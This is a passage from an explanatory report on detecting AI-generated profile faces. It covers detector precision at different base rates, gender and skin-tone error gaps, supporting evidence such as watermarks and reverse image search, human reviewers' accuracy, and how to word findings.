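The other available figures cover all images, not just faces. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a result that AI-generated pictures made up less than 0.5% of image posts on Reddit through late 2023. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) reports that 12.33% of images in posts about the US election on X were AI-generated. Because these shares differ so much, the same detector would be nearly useless in some of these places and very precise in others.

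| Pictures | Share generated | Precision at a 0.5% false positive rate | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter profiles, lowest estimate | 0.021% | 4% | 67% |
| Twitter profiles, Ricker and colleagues | 0.052% | 9% | 84% |
| Reddit image posts, upper limit for 2023 | 0.5% | 50% | 98% |
| Election images on X | 12.33% | 96% | more than 99% |

(All rows assume 98% recall.)

A site can improve precision by checking only the pictures that are more likely to show generated faces. Discarding Twitter pictures without a large enough face raises the share of generated faces from 0.052% to 0.12%, which would increase precision from 9% to 19% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Checking only accounts that already look suspicious could help far more. If one in ten of those accounts had a generated face, precision would be about 96% at the same false positive rate.

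A site that wants to measure its own share can't simply count flags. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which studies text, treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement and corrects for its known errors. A standard correction is

true share = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

In the example with a million pictures, the detector flags 0.5507%. With F = 0.5% and R = 98%, the formula recovers the true share of generated faces, 0.052%. If the tester had wrongly measured F as 0.45%, the estimate would be 0.103%, and with 0.55% it would be almost zero. When generated faces are this rare, a small error in the false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. Ricker and colleagues avoided much of this problem by checking the flagged pictures by hand.

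### Unequal error rates

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher one for some groups of people. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (Brown and Russell, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which one deepfake detector wrongly flagged 14.0% of women and 7.7% of men. On a site with equal numbers of each, nearly two thirds of the people wrongly flagged would be women.

*AI-Face* (2024, revised 2025) compares twelve detectors on a mixture of face swaps, GAN faces and diffusion faces. Ten had an AUC above 0.98, but the false positive rates ranged from 11% to 20%. The detectors flagged real women more often than real men, even though the collection had similar numbers of each.

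They also flagged people with lighter skin more often. The three lightest skin tones made up less than 1% of the collection, so a shortage of examples is a plausible cause. Other studies, often using training sets of mostly white faces, have found worse performance for people with darker skin. The group with the most errors may therefore depend on who is underrepresented in the training images, but that doesn't explain the higher rate for women in this collection.

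A detector can also look fair on one set of photographs and unfair on another. The benchmark's developers ran the same detectors on a separate collection of only real faces, whose subjects had reported their own gender. Each detector wrongly flagged between 7% and 32% of these faces. The CLIP-based detector had one of the better fairness results on the original collection, but on this one it had the highest false positive rate, and its accuracy gap between genders grew from 1.6 to 7.6 points. A small gap doesn't guarantee few errors, since another detector had a gap of only 0.6 points but flagged a fifth of the real faces.

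Detectors can also miss some kinds of generated faces more often than others. In *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025) used StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate faces in every combination of 25 attributes, such as age, hair colour and makeup. They compared recall between faces that differed in one attribute. Each attribute made a statistically significant difference to recall for at least one of five detectors, after correction for the number of tests. One detector, for example, missed blond faces more often than black-haired ones.

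This matters because someone making a fake profile can choose the face. But with so many images, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Four of the five detectors were also trained on face swaps, so the results are weak evidence about detectors built for wholly generated faces. The test also used no real photographs, so it can't show whose photographs would be wrongly flagged as generated.

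Two methods from 2026 are meant to reduce the gaps without training a new detector from scratch. *FYC* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an existing detector so that its average scores for real faces differ less between groups, then gives each of six groups, defined by gender and skin tone, its own threshold. On the benchmark's mixed images, this reduced the largest gap in error rates by 38% to 70% and the overall false positive rate by 78% to 92%, depending on the detector.

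Their way of choosing thresholds would be wrong for profile pictures, though. For each group g, it picks the threshold τ with the largest value of

TPR_g(τ) − FPR_g(τ)

This gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one percentage point of false positives. If 520 faces in a million are generated, one point of recall is about 5 generated faces, while one point of false positives is about 10,000 real people. A site could keep the separate thresholds but set each to give the same very low false positive rate. It would still have to record or guess each user's gender and skin tone.

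Brown and Russell's method avoids these labels. A small network takes the detector's output and 512 numbers that describe the face, and learns a correction for the kinds of faces on which the detector tends to be wrong. This reduced the average mismatch between scores and actual probabilities by 73% for one detector on a collection of altered faces. Ezeakunne and colleagues, who have a competing method, point out that in the published results it only marginally reduced differences in error rates on familiar data, and increased them on unfamiliar data. A site would need to test the method on its own pictures.

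At a false positive rate of 0.01%, even 100,000 real photographs from one group would give only 10 false positives on average. A more practical check is to count the flags that reviewers overturn for each group and divide by that group's share of all the pictures checked. The Twitter study couldn't look for this kind of pattern because the detector flagged only about five real faces in the test set.

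### Looking for other evidence

A reviewer should start with the best available copy of the picture, usually an early or large one, because a detector's score on it tends to be more reliable, and then run a reverse image search. If the same photograph appears years earlier under another name, someone probably stole it, and the detector may well be wrong to flag the face as AI-generated.

Finding no match is weak evidence of generation, because a selfie that someone took this morning has no earlier copies either.

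Searching within the site can be more useful. In one group of 1,579 spam accounts that Ricker and colleagues studied, over 99% had a profile picture that also appeared on another account with a generated face. All but three accounts were created in the same five days in February 2023, and about 95% had exactly 106 followers. Compression doesn't remove these patterns, since they don't depend on subtle traces in the pixels. However, they are evidence of a coordinated network, which can also use stolen photographs.

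Marks left by the generator can support a finding. Some of the pictures Yang and colleagues collected had visible watermarks identifying them as machine-made. The other marks differ mainly in how re-posting the file affects them.

| Evidence | After re-posting | If the reviewer finds it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Stays unless someone crops or paints over it | Strong, although people can add a fake one | Very weak evidence of a real photograph |
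| Invisible watermark | Often stays, but heavy processing can weaken it | Strong, if the generator's company can confirm it | Very weak, since many generators add none |
| Content credentials in the metadata | Gone if the site discards metadata, or after a screenshot | Strong, if the signature is valid | Almost no evidence either way |
| The same picture online before such generators existed | Stays findable while the old page is online | Strong evidence of a real photograph | Weak |

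A generator's watermark doesn't prove that the person is invented, because a real person's photograph edited with the generator may carry the same mark. Content credentials sometimes record the edit. If they don't, the reviewer may have to ask the account's owner for the original photograph.

A generated picture doesn't prove that an account is fake either. Nine months after the study, Twitter had suspended 52% of the flagged accounts, compared with 5% of accounts with real pictures, but it had not suspended almost half of the flagged accounts. Some people may use a generated face for privacy.

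### How well can people judge a face?

Untrained people are bad at identifying AI-generated images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on real photographs and difficult Midjourney images. They were right 54% of the time on average, barely better than guessing, and practice helped little. People also tend to overestimate their ability, according to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, which describes a test of 125 people.

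Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether five minutes of training helps people spot AI-generated faces (*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*). They compared ordinary participants with super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The training pointed out faults such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then gave feedback on ten practice faces.

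| Group | Generated faces caught, untrained | Caught after training | Real faces called fake after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | about 30% | 51% | 49% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | 37% |

The last column, taken from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, shows that ordinary participants called real and generated faces fake about equally often, so they were still guessing despite their 51%. Super-recognisers did better than chance after training, but they still called 37% of real faces fake, so nobody should lose an account based only on a reviewer's judgment.

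*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, a 2026 study at the Australian National University by Dawel, George and colleagues, got much better results with training based on overall impressions instead of visible faults. Generated faces tend to be closer to the average than real ones, and untrained people often take this as a sign that a face is real.

The 45 participants rated about 100 faces for six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were generated, but not how the six qualities differed between generated and real faces. Participants had to learn that for themselves in a session of about an hour.

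Before and after the training, participants saw three new faces at a time and picked the generated one. *People can learn to spot AI faces* reports that average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%. Every participant improved, and several came close to 100%. The researchers ruled out practice as the explanation by using a control group that took the tests without the training. A team in Canada repeated the experiment with other participants and got similar results, and the training also worked online.

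This is good evidence that people can learn to tell real faces from those made by one generator. All the generated faces came from StyleGAN3, and the researchers don't yet know whether the skill lasts or transfers to other models. LinkedIn's detector already caught 99.9% of StyleGAN3 faces, so the training has so far helped people spot faces that software already detects well. An average-looking face could also be a poor cue for images from a diffusion model when the prompt asks for a crooked nose and a scar.

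The test was also easier in one way than reviewing flagged pictures, because participants knew that exactly one of the three faces was generated. In the usual statistical model of such choices, 80% in this test corresponds to about 80% accuracy on single faces, both real and generated. Suppose that a reviewer with this skill checks the flags from the million profile pictures, and that the reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's:

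- With a false positive rate of 0.5%, the reviewer keeps about 410 of 510 generated faces and 1,000 of 5,000 real ones. Precision rises from 9% to 29%.
- With a rate of 0.01%, the reviewer keeps about 410 generated faces and 20 real ones. Precision rises from 84% to 95%.

So human review can't make up for a badly chosen threshold. In both cases, review also discards a fifth of the correct detections. The actual gain from review would probably be smaller, because a smooth, symmetrical portrait could mislead both the reviewer and the detector.

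Group review can still produce many false alarms. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines a Reddit group whose members judge images and videos together. They caught about 80% of the AI-generated posts, but 37% of the posts they called AI-generated were real. Photographs caused the most false alarms. In Gray and colleagues' test, untrained people instead called too many faces real. The Reddit users had come to look for fakes, which may explain the difference.

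Reviewers of a flagged queue may have the same bias as the Reddit users. A site can reduce this bias by hiding the detector's score and mixing in pictures that the detector didn't flag. The mixed-in pictures also show how often each reviewer wrongly calls an ordinary user's photograph generated. Two reviewers should judge each face separately before discussing it. They should see the face before the profile, since a suspicious post can influence their judgment.

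### Wording a finding

A finding shouldn't present the detector's score as a probability. On Twitter, for example, a score of 0.97 would have been below the threshold. A finding should give the detector's name and version, the date, the score, the threshold and the false positive rate on similar photographs. It should also give the estimated precision, since few readers will work that out from the false positive rate.

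The wording should depend on what the reviewer found.

| Evidence | Reasonable wording |
|---|---|
| A flag from a detector with 9% precision | "An automated check selected this picture for review. Most pictures it selects are real." |
| A flag from a detector with about 84% precision, and nothing else | "This picture is probably AI-generated. About one in six pictures flagged this way is real." |
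| A flag, a close StyleGAN2 reconstruction, and the same face on 40 new accounts | "This is almost certainly a generated face. The same picture appears on 40 accounts created in the same week." |
| A confirmed watermark from an image generator | "An AI tool made or edited this picture. We have not established whether the person exists." |
| No flag and no watermark | "We found no evidence that this picture is AI-generated. That does not prove it is a photograph." |

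The difference between "AI-generated" and "edited with AI" matters most for people who have only sharpened or retouched their own photograph. A reviewer who can't tell whether a face was generated or edited should mention both possibilities.

Wrong findings can also harm people other than the account's owner. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) warns that viewers may dismiss genuine visual evidence because they suspect manipulation. A newsroom that wrongly calls a witness's portrait AI-generated gives readers a reason to doubt everything else the witness provided. Before publishing, the newsroom should contact the witness and ask for the original file or a short live video call. A site should let users appeal and keep the exact file it checked so others can repeat the test.
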